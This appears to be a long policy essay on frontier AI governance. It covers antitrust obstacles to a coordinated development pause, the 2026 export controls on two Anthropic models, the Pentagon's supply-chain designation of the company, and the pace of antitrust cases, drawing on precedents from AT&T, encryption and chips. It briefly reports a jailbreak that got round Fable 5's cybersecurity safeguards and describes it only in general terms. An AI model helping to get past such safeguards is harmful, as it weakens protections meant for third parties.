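Under guidelines issued in 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department generally wouldn't challenge a research collaboration on antitrust grounds if at least three independent rivals were doing similar work. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Restoring this protection wouldn't help much with a pause in frontier AI development. A pause works only if nearly all the leading developers join, but the protection would apply only if at least three rivals stayed out, and they could continue their work.

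More competitors also make a pause harder to keep. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of honouring an agreement to pause, the chance that all of them do is 73 percent with three developers and 35 percent with ten. Open-weight developers are four to six months behind the leaders and could catch up during a six-month pause unless they joined it.

### The calls of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed slowing development in three steps, beginning with independent evaluators working inside AI companies. He also asked the government for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within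 hours.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, nevertheless said the company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and had already been doing so for weeks. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent. Airlines share safety information, but that doesn't permit them to agree on how many flights to offer.

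Federal agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about hacking threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that warnings about a weakness in a model or a malicious use could be treated the same way, while discussions of release dates or training budgets are closer to the decisions rivals are supposed to compete on. The race model gives another reason for caution about such discussions, because developers who tell each other how far they have got but don't agree to slow down may race harder.

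Smaller competitors and antitrust officials were suspicious of the request. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a personal capacity that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry" to protect them from challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

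The suspicion is reasonable, since AT&T's warnings about the Hush-A-Phone also protected its business. AI developers share commercial interests too. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies copying their models. That protects their revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. But the danger can be real even when the companies warning of it have a commercial motive, and the July attack is stronger evidence of danger than any AT&T had.

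The government has so far been more willing to consider guidance than an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing antitrust at the Justice Department, said in September that officials were considering an update to the 2014 policy. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory but said none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had sought a narrower exemption even before Amodei's essay, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

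The White House also encouraged companies to cooperate. On 29 September, several signed a voluntary accord to meet regularly, set safety standards and use outside auditors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. The FTC meanwhile opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies. The accord doesn't change the Sherman Act, so companies that set standards together still can't agree to limit output.

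Private lawsuits are a further risk, and official guidance can't prevent them. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new suit alleging that leading developers coordinated to slow the technology down. Most experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November still opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. The agencies had an opportunity to provide it because they were revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, as the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) had reported in July.

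The telephone and platform precedents support more competition in AI products whose likely harms are ordinary or systemic, including most of those that businesses now buy. They don't support unrestricted entry or access for models that could cause a catastrophe. For those models, another competitor benefits the public only if lower prices and stronger defences outweigh the extra risk to third parties, and regulators would need better safety tests to judge whether that is the case.

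## National security and technology firms

Governments have treated frontier AI as a matter of national security, as they did telephones, computers and encryption, because many of its capabilities have both civilian and military uses. People draw opposite predictions from this history. Some expect military ties to protect the largest AI developers from a break-up, as they protected AT&T in the 1950s. Others expect a government that considers AI vital to restrict the companies that sell it, perhaps with little warning.

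### Customer, funder, protector and restrictor

The American government was the first important customer for integrated circuits, which put several transistors on one chip. Early chips cost too much for most commercial products, but weight and reliability mattered more than price in a missile or a spacecraft. The Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile's guidance computer, and NASA chose them for Apollo's. According to the economist John Tilton's figures, the government bought the entire American output in 1962, at an average of $50 per chip. By 1968 the price was $2.33 and the government's share was 37 percent. Government orders helped Texas Instruments and Fairchild overtake the established makers of vacuum tubes. Military buyers often insisted on a second supplier for each part, which spread the technology to rivals.

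Government funding strengthened IBM, which went on to dominate mainframes. In the 1950s the Air Force paid for SAGE, a network of computers that combined radar reports to direct fighters against Soviet bombers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the design, and IBM won the contract to build the machines. IBM earned roughly $500 million from SAGE and learned to mass-produce magnetic-core memory, which it then used in commercial computers.

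Sematech, a research consortium founded in 1987, divided public money among 14 American chipmakers that feared losing the industry to Japan. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year. Smaller companies complained that Sematech favoured large ones. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later estimated that members cut their own research spending after joining. The members may have stopped duplicating one another's work, but in that case the public money may have paid for little extra research.

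AT&T is the clearest case of protection. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the company from Western Electric, its equipment maker, which also built the Army's Nike anti-aircraft missiles. The Defense Department asked for a delay during the Korean War, and in 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general urging him to avoid a break-up. A House subcommittee later found that Wilson's letter drew on material from AT&T's Bell System. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but largely confined it to regulated communications and government work.

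In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger made the same plea without success, arguing that the armed forces needed a single integrated telephone network. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, continued with a second case against AT&T anyway, and the company agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies. The settlement required those companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, so the armed forces kept the coordination they wanted without one company owning the whole network.

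A government can restrict a technology firm, as the United States did with Huawei. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese company on the Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. Google could no longer provide its apps for new Huawei phones. In 2020 the department extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and TSMC stopped producing Huawei's processors. Huawei's revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, while Ericsson and Nokia gained customers in countries that excluded Huawei's network equipment. But the restrictions divided the market and gave Huawei a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and by 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

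### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added cybersecurity safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving access to any "foreign person", wherever located. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, reports that he also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

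The order also applied inside the United States. It barred an Indian engineer in Seattle on a temporary visa from using Fable 5, but not a colleague with permanent residence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night and left its other models running.

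Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Many requests reach Anthropic through another company's software, so it may know which company is paying but not who typed the question. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that customers might have to trace every internal tool and agent that could pass a foreign employee's request to the models.

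Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, from a trusted partner that CNN identified as Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without a full account of the jailbreak and the tests.

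On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable remained unavailable. Meanwhile, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI complied but said this shouldn't become the long-term default. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Gold notes that neither side explained what had changed in Fable.

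### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. His letter was new in covering every foreigner in the world. The department had often sent these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, and public rules frequently followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In August 2022, Nvidia received one about its A100 and H100 chips, six weeks before the government published broad controls.

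It relied on two legal grounds. One was a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for barring civilians in countries such as Norway. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that provision (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

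Even if the models are a technology the department may control, it isn't clear that answering a question exports them. The rules treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If an American company shows controlled source code to a French engineer in Boston, for example, that is a "deemed export" to France. But a person who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the parameters or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Mayer Brown cites three earlier advisory opinions that remote use of software is not an export. It also cites a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department the power to control remote use, which suggests that the department doesn't already have it.

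The department's best reply is probably that distillation lets a rival extract some of a model's abilities from its answers alone. The *Harvard Law Review* essay is sceptical of this argument, because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Another theory is that some answers, such as instructions for making a controlled item, are controlled technology. That could justify restricting those answers, but the letter restricted the whole model.

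No court decided the matter. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned. The government could therefore send another letter, and the company that received it would have no ruling to rely on.

### What happened with encryption

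Within hours of the shutdown, critics compared it with the encryption controls of the 1990s. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who noted that such attempts to restrict software exports had generally failed.

In 1995 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and most other users one with 40-bit keys. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. That year the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days, mostly with idle workstations. A 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long to find at the same speed.

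Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann's email program PGP reached other countries over the internet soon after he released it in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. His supporters later exported the source code legally as a printed book, because the controls didn't cover paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000, the government lifted most of the controls, which had cost American companies sales and helped foreign suppliers enter the market.

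| | Encryption in the 1990s | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | AI chips since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials controlled | Programs and source code | Access to a service | Physical processors |
| Who could get around it | Anyone with a copy | Almost nobody, once Anthropic switched the models off | Smugglers, and companies renting chips abroad |
| Outcome | The government lifted most limits in 2000 | Worldwide shutdown, withdrawn after 18 days | China has fewer advanced chips and is building its own |

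Encryption was hard to control because PGP's users had the program on their own computers, so the government would have had to find every copy. The comparison fails for Fable because it runs on computers that Anthropic owns or rents, and the government needed to persuade only one company. Open-weight models are much more like PGP. The US government could forbid an American developer to publish a model's parameters, but it couldn't recall parameters that were already public, and it has no authority over what Moonshot publishes in China.

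The encryption controls also failed because foreign companies could write equally strong products. Open-weight models were about four to six months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so shutting foreigners out of a closed model might preserve an advantage for that long. Eighteen days was too short to show whether it would do so.

### Chips and foreign subsidiaries

Chips are easier to control than software because only a few factories make the best ones. In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits by slowing the connections between chips, and DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s. The government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers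 in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

The policy therefore loosened some restrictions and tightened others. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said in June that it made no sense to sell advanced chips to China and also ban the British from using the best American models. The commercial case for selling chips is that it keeps Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia, but the same argument would apply to models.

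A Chinese company can also use a restricted chip without importing it, by renting time on one in another country. On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule meant to prevent this, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to find out whether a customer has direct or indirect owners in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a higher risk of diversion. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the licences.

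Similar gaps exist for models. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with suspected links to the Chinese military, but the restrictions on them didn't cover their subsidiaries' use of AI. The think tank compares this with spyware companies' use of foreign subsidiaries to escape export controls, and recommends tracing ownership through every reseller.

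The spyware comparison is useful but incomplete. Spyware makers were sellers who moved so they could keep selling. In AI, the buyers use the subsidiaries, while the main sellers are large American companies that can close an account in minutes and would find it very hard to leave the country. The government can give these sellers strong reasons to check who controls their customers, but it can't easily tell them the answer when a customer's shareholders are other companies in three countries.

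### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The June order came during a separate dispute over how the US military could use Claude. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

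On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable.

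Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on the first law, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary". She found that Hegseth had no authority for the wider boycott and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo written after the president's announcement. One of the government's main fears was that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company had no access to the model once the department had installed it. On 4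 March, two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat in that memo, a senior official emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ.

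The second ruling gives the government great freedom, because every developer trains its models to refuse something. Seventeen former national security officials warned that the ruling could discourage safeguards and cause the government to lose access to good models, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the armed forces can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason for labeling the company a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse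 (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

### How AI differs from Cold War technology

Fairchild and Texas Instruments sold chips to the government before most businesses could afford them. AI developers built their models with private money, mostly for private customers, and the government became a customer later. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A customer that small can't direct an industry as the Air Force did in 1962.

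The government's power over AI companies comes more from what it can forbid than from what it pays them. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer buys Claude for 10,000 employees, of whom 2,000 do military work. Under the surviving designation, those 2,000 have to stop using it for that work. Under the boycott that Lin struck down, the manufacturer would have had to cancel all 10,000 subscriptions or give up its military contracts. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times what the Pentagon was paying it.

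The public also uses nearly the same product as the government. Nobody outside the government had much use for a missile's guidance computer, so restricting it inconvenienced few people. The June order interrupted a service that, by Anthropic's account, reached hundreds of millions of people. Sharing a product can also cause problems for the government. In 2025, safeguards in the commercial version of Claude blocked some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange an exception.

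Finally, the state depends on a few suppliers it doesn't control. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that before the dispute Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But in April, according to press reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model, less than two months after Trump had told every agency to stop using the company's technology. A supplier of routine work is easier to replace than one whose model is the best at something the government urgently needs.

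### Protection or exposure

AT&T escaped a break-up in 1956 partly because the Defense Department relied on it as a single integrated company during the Cold War and defended it. No AI developer clearly has that position. The Pentagon can buy from several developers, and it led the attack on Anthropic. AT&T's protection ended when an antitrust chief refused to defer to the military. According to Johnson, Nvidia's importance to national security hasn't prevented a Justice Department antitrust investigation either.

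National security concerns could still come to protect an AI company from antitrust enforcement. If one company had the only model that could defend military networks against a new kind of attack, officials might resist anything that disrupted the company, including an antitrust remedy. They might also argue that breaking up an American developer would help China. Courts could be receptive to these arguments. In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The ruling hurt Anthropic, but the same deference to the military could help a company the Pentagon wanted to keep.

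The evidence that developers are exposed to government action is more direct. Within four months, the government ordered its agencies to drop one of the leading developers and then, through an order in June, caused it to switch off its best models worldwide. The June order depended on what the models could do, so a developer with no military contracts could receive one too. Both measures took effect in hours or days, whereas the antitrust cases against AT&T took years.

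The administration's hostility to Anthropic may make 2026 a poor guide to how governments will treat other companies. But the White House also asked OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, to restrict GPT-5.6. Any future commerce secretary can still use the "is informed" letter unless a court or Congress limits it.

History therefore gives reason to expect that states will involve themselves in frontier AI, but not that their involvement will protect the largest developers. Protection would require a government that depends on one company and wants to keep it intact. For now, the evidence better supports a prediction of sudden restrictions, which are most likely to be effective against closed models because their developers can switch them off.

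## Antitrust cases and model generations

In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and withdrew them 18 days later. Antitrust cases move much more slowly, and some people conclude that they are pointless in AI:

1. A major monopoly case takes about five years, and some take more than ten.
2. The leading AI model typically keeps its place for about seven weeks.
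3. The market that a court has to judge changes as fast as the models.
4. So any remedy will come too late to matter.

After American judges ruled on Google and Meta in 2025, CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the break-up of AT&T came when technology was relatively stable, whereas digital markets now change faster than courts can act. Adam Kovacevich, who heads an industry group funded by large technology companies, called innovation a hare and antitrust law a tortoise, according to Gulf Times.

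### How long the cases took

| Case | Filed | Ruling on liability | Remedy | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US v. IBM | January 1969 | None | None | Government dropped the case in January 1982 |
| US v. AT&T | November 1974 | None | Break-up agreed in January 1982 | Break-up took effect in January 1984 |
| US v. Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000, partly upheld in June 2001 | Break-up ordered in June 2000 and overturned a year later; limits on conduct approved in November 2002 | Last limits expired in May 2011 |
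| US v. Google (search) | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025 | Both sides appealed in early 2026 |
| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | November 2025, in Meta's favour | None | FTC appealed in January 2026 |

The IBM case lasted 677 weeks. At today's rate of one leading model every seven weeks, a case that long would span about 97 model generations. Google's case took 254 weeks from complaint to remedy ruling, or about 36 generations at the same rate.

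The first two premises are therefore sound. The third is the doubtful one.

### What changes as fast as the models

An antitrust case about one model would probably fail. Suppose the Justice Department had sued OpenAI in mid-2023 for monopolising frontier AI with GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index less than a year later, long before a trial could have started.

Monopoly cases are usually about what a company did to keep rivals out, such as signing exclusive contracts or buying a competitor. Those arrangements last much longer than a model generation. AI laboratories' cloud contracts run for years, and Google paid for more than a decade to be the default search engine.

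The Google case tests the third premise. Nearly five years after the complaint, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google still dominated search. No existing rival had taken market share from it, and no new search engine had entered. The leading AI model, by contrast, had changed many times since GPT-4.

How quickly a case goes out of date also depends on how the court defines the market. Berin, Suzor and Cerione, in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that judges will have to decide whether chips, cloud services and models are separate markets or one integrated stack. A complaint about access to cloud capacity could still be relevant after five years, while one about the market for the best coding model might be out of date before discovery, the stage when each side collects the other's documents.

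### Generative AI in the Google ruling

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, two years after the government sued Google. No witness at the liability trial a year later described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in spring 2025 did. Judge Mehta wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that AI had "changed the course of this case".

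Judge Mehta used AI partly as a reason to extend the remedy against Google. The ban on exclusive deals covers Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine. Google also has to share some search data with qualified competitors and sell them search results, and companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity can qualify. Google objected that chatbots weren't part of the markets it had monopolised. Mehta replied that the court in the Microsoft case had extended its remedy from browsers to server software because servers had become a newer threat to Windows.

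AI was also one reason Mehta refused to ban Google from paying Apple, Samsung and others for default placement, as the government wanted. He agreed that the payments discouraged those companies from switching. But a ban could cost phone makers and small browser developers such as Mozilla a lot of income, and many would probably keep Google as the default anyway, saving Google billions of dollars. He also thought continued payments were easier to accept now that investors were investing heavily in AI companies that might challenge Google. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition didn't recover, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

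Mehta didn't make Google sell its Chrome browser, mainly because Google hadn't used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints and because separating the browser from Google's computer systems would be "incredibly messy". CEPA suggests that AI also explains the decision.

The evidence that AI threatened Google was mixed. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were using chatbots. But Google searches in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent after the company began putting AI answers above the results. Mehta called generative AI highly competitive, although OpenAI had estimated its share of the American market at about 85 percent in December 2024. He gave more weight to the number of new entrants and to how often the best model changed.

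The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* objects that the remedies help companies build conventional search engines, which nobody is likely to do now. This overlooks that the remedies also extend to AI companies. Chatbots often look up search results to give current information. OpenAI once asked Google for search results, and Google declined.

The long delay even helped the government in one respect, because a judgment written in 2022 would probably have left chatbots out. The actual judgment will last six years, or about 45 model generations. It bars Google from making default payments conditional on a commitment of more than a year, so a rival with a better product can bid for the default position about every seven generations.

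Writing such rules also takes time. Mehta needed another *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), dated 5 December and 95 pages long, to deal with the wording of the judgment.

### TikTok in the Meta ruling

The Meta case gives the futility argument more support. The FTC claimed that Meta had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for sharing with friends, by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg found that this was no longer a separate market. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), friends' posts now take up only 17 percent of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spend on Instagram. They mostly watch short videos from strangers, as they do on TikTok.

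If TikTok and YouTube are counted as competitors, Meta had about 30 percent of the time people spent on these apps, far too little for a monopoly. Without YouTube, its share was 54 percent by the FTC expert's measure, which Judge Boasberg also thought was too low. His 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether to dismiss the case did not mention TikTok.

This change was decisive because the statute under which the FTC sued lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg therefore required proof that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of whether it had one in 2012. The FTC argued that it should be able to redress lingering harm from an old violation. He answered that such a system might be sensible, but Congress hadn't enacted it. Under his reading, a company in a fast-changing market can win simply because the case takes long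 enough. Delay didn't protect Google in the same way, since Mehta could order it to share some of the gains from its past violations.

Still, the court was responsible for only part of the delay. The FTC had reviewed both purchases and let them go ahead. It sued eight years after Meta bought Instagram, by which time TikTok had arrived in the United States. A case filed in 2013 would have involved a very different market, though the FTC would have had much less evidence of what Instagram could become.

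### Acting before a market tips

In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi draw the opposite lesson from slow cases, that officials should act sooner because a market that has tipped to one company is very hard to reopen. Competition officials have told them that their agencies missed the network effects and data advantages that helped Google, Amazon and Meta grow.

They also describe a "Venus flytrap" strategy, in which a company opens its platform to attract developers and customers, then closes it and raises fees once they depend on it. Google's Android is their main example. They expect something similar with AI models, since developers who build on a model may find it hard to leave.

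Their argument is stronger for platforms than for models. Customers face switching costs, but new business has gone to several AI developers, and the lead in business adoption has already passed from one developer to another. Some of their evidence is also weak. Meta's shares jumped 20 percent the day after senators berated its chief executive in early 2024, and they infer that investors saw no threat to its dominance. But Meta had also just reported excellent results and announced its first dividend.

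Critics reply that early action can punish companies for conduct that does no harm. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* says that AI markets have not tipped so far, and that the most visible leader in consumer AI is OpenAI rather than one of the older giants. It cites the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who warned in 2024 that officials might presume partnerships and minority investments harmful before they had enough evidence. Such deals may give a laboratory the computing power to challenge the leader.

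The two sides disagree partly about which mistake costs more. Let *p* be the chance that a practice will do lasting harm, *L* the cost of that harm, and *K* the cost of stopping the practice if it is harmless. If stopping it early would prevent all the harm, officials should act when

p > K / (K + L)

Suppose a practice, if harmful, would cause lasting harm costing $2 billion. If permanently banning it would cost $3 billion when it is harmless, officials should act only if they are at least 60 percent sure that it is harmful. If a temporary order would instead cost $500 million, they need to be only 20 percent sure. Nobody can measure these amounts precisely, but the comparison shows why a reversible order needs less proof than a break-up.

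### What slow cases changed

Even a slow case can have large effects if the remedy gives other companies access to something of lasting value. The 1956 settlement with AT&T came after seven years of litigation and left the company intact, but it required the Bell System to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, free of charge to almost any American company.

Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer measured the effect of free licences in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). The settlement covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. The economists compared each with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that inventors had cited equally often before the case. If free licences made no difference, later inventors should have kept citing both groups at similar rates.

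Other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by about 17 percent more over the first five years. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for over two-thirds of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for large, established firms. Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, but it is hard to think of another reason for the two groups to diverge at that time.

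The increase didn't extend to telephone equipment. Bell still bought nearly all its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a newcomer with a free licence had few customers. Similarly, the data a rival search engine gets under the Google remedy may not help it much if Google can still pay to be the default on most phones.

The patents were also still useful after seven years in court. American patents then lasted 17 years, and engineers were only beginning to find uses for the transistor. Seven years is about 52 model generations. If a court ordered OpenAI to publish GPT-4's parameters after a case that long, its rivals would receive an obsolete model. An order to share search data, or to give other assistants access to a phone's functions, would stay useful much longer.

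Companies may also change their behaviour before a court orders them to. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would charge separately for software, which made it easier for independent software companies to compete. IBM had been considering this before the lawsuit, and historians disagree about how much the legal pressure mattered. Google told Mehta that it had already removed the offending terms from its contracts. Motorola, one of Google's partners, has since agreed to put Perplexity's app on new phones, though not on the home screen.

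People often claim that the Microsoft case made room for Google. Microsoft controlled both Windows and the leading browser when Google was small, and could have steered users to its own search engine, but it had reason to be careful because officials were watching. In 2007 it agreed to change the desktop search in Windows Vista after Google complained to the officials who supervised the settlement. Bill Gates has also said that the case distracted him while Microsoft was developing software for phones.

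But Google was already the leading search engine by 2007, and it had grown largely because people liked its results and could reach them by typing an address. Internet Explorer still had over 90 percent of the browser market when the court approved the settlement in 2002, so the case hadn't loosened Microsoft's control over browsers. The case probably made Microsoft more cautious, but it is impossible to know whether Google would have failed without it.

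### Interim measures on WhatsApp

Officials can sometimes use interim measures to order a company to stop a practice while they investigate it. In Europe, they must show that the company has probably broken the law and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable damage to competition.

The first important use of this power in AI concerns WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced new terms that would bar general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from the service starting in January 2026, leaving Meta AI as the only one. Meta said chatbots strained systems it had built for messages between businesses and their customers. The change resembles the flytrap that Stucke and Ezrachi describe, because Meta had let the chatbots in before deciding to shut them out.

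Italy's competition authority acted first. Since July, it had been investigating whether Meta was wrongly favouring its own assistant on WhatsApp (Italian Competition Authority, 2025). It added the new terms to that investigation on 25 November and ordered interim measures before the end of December. It could act so quickly partly because it had already studied WhatsApp's position.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December. In February it said it intended to impose interim measures (Eunews, 2026), and in April it sent Meta further objections. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access for rival assistants until the investigation ends, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* (2026). The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had praised the Commission in February for moving exceptionally fast.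 But the Commission's top competition official complained that European law makes imposing interim measures slower than it is in Italy or Brazil, according to MLex's *Italy, Brazil’s speedy WhatsApp interventions highlight limits of EU rules*. The Commission moved faster in 2019, taking less than four months to impose interim measures on the chipmaker Broadcom.

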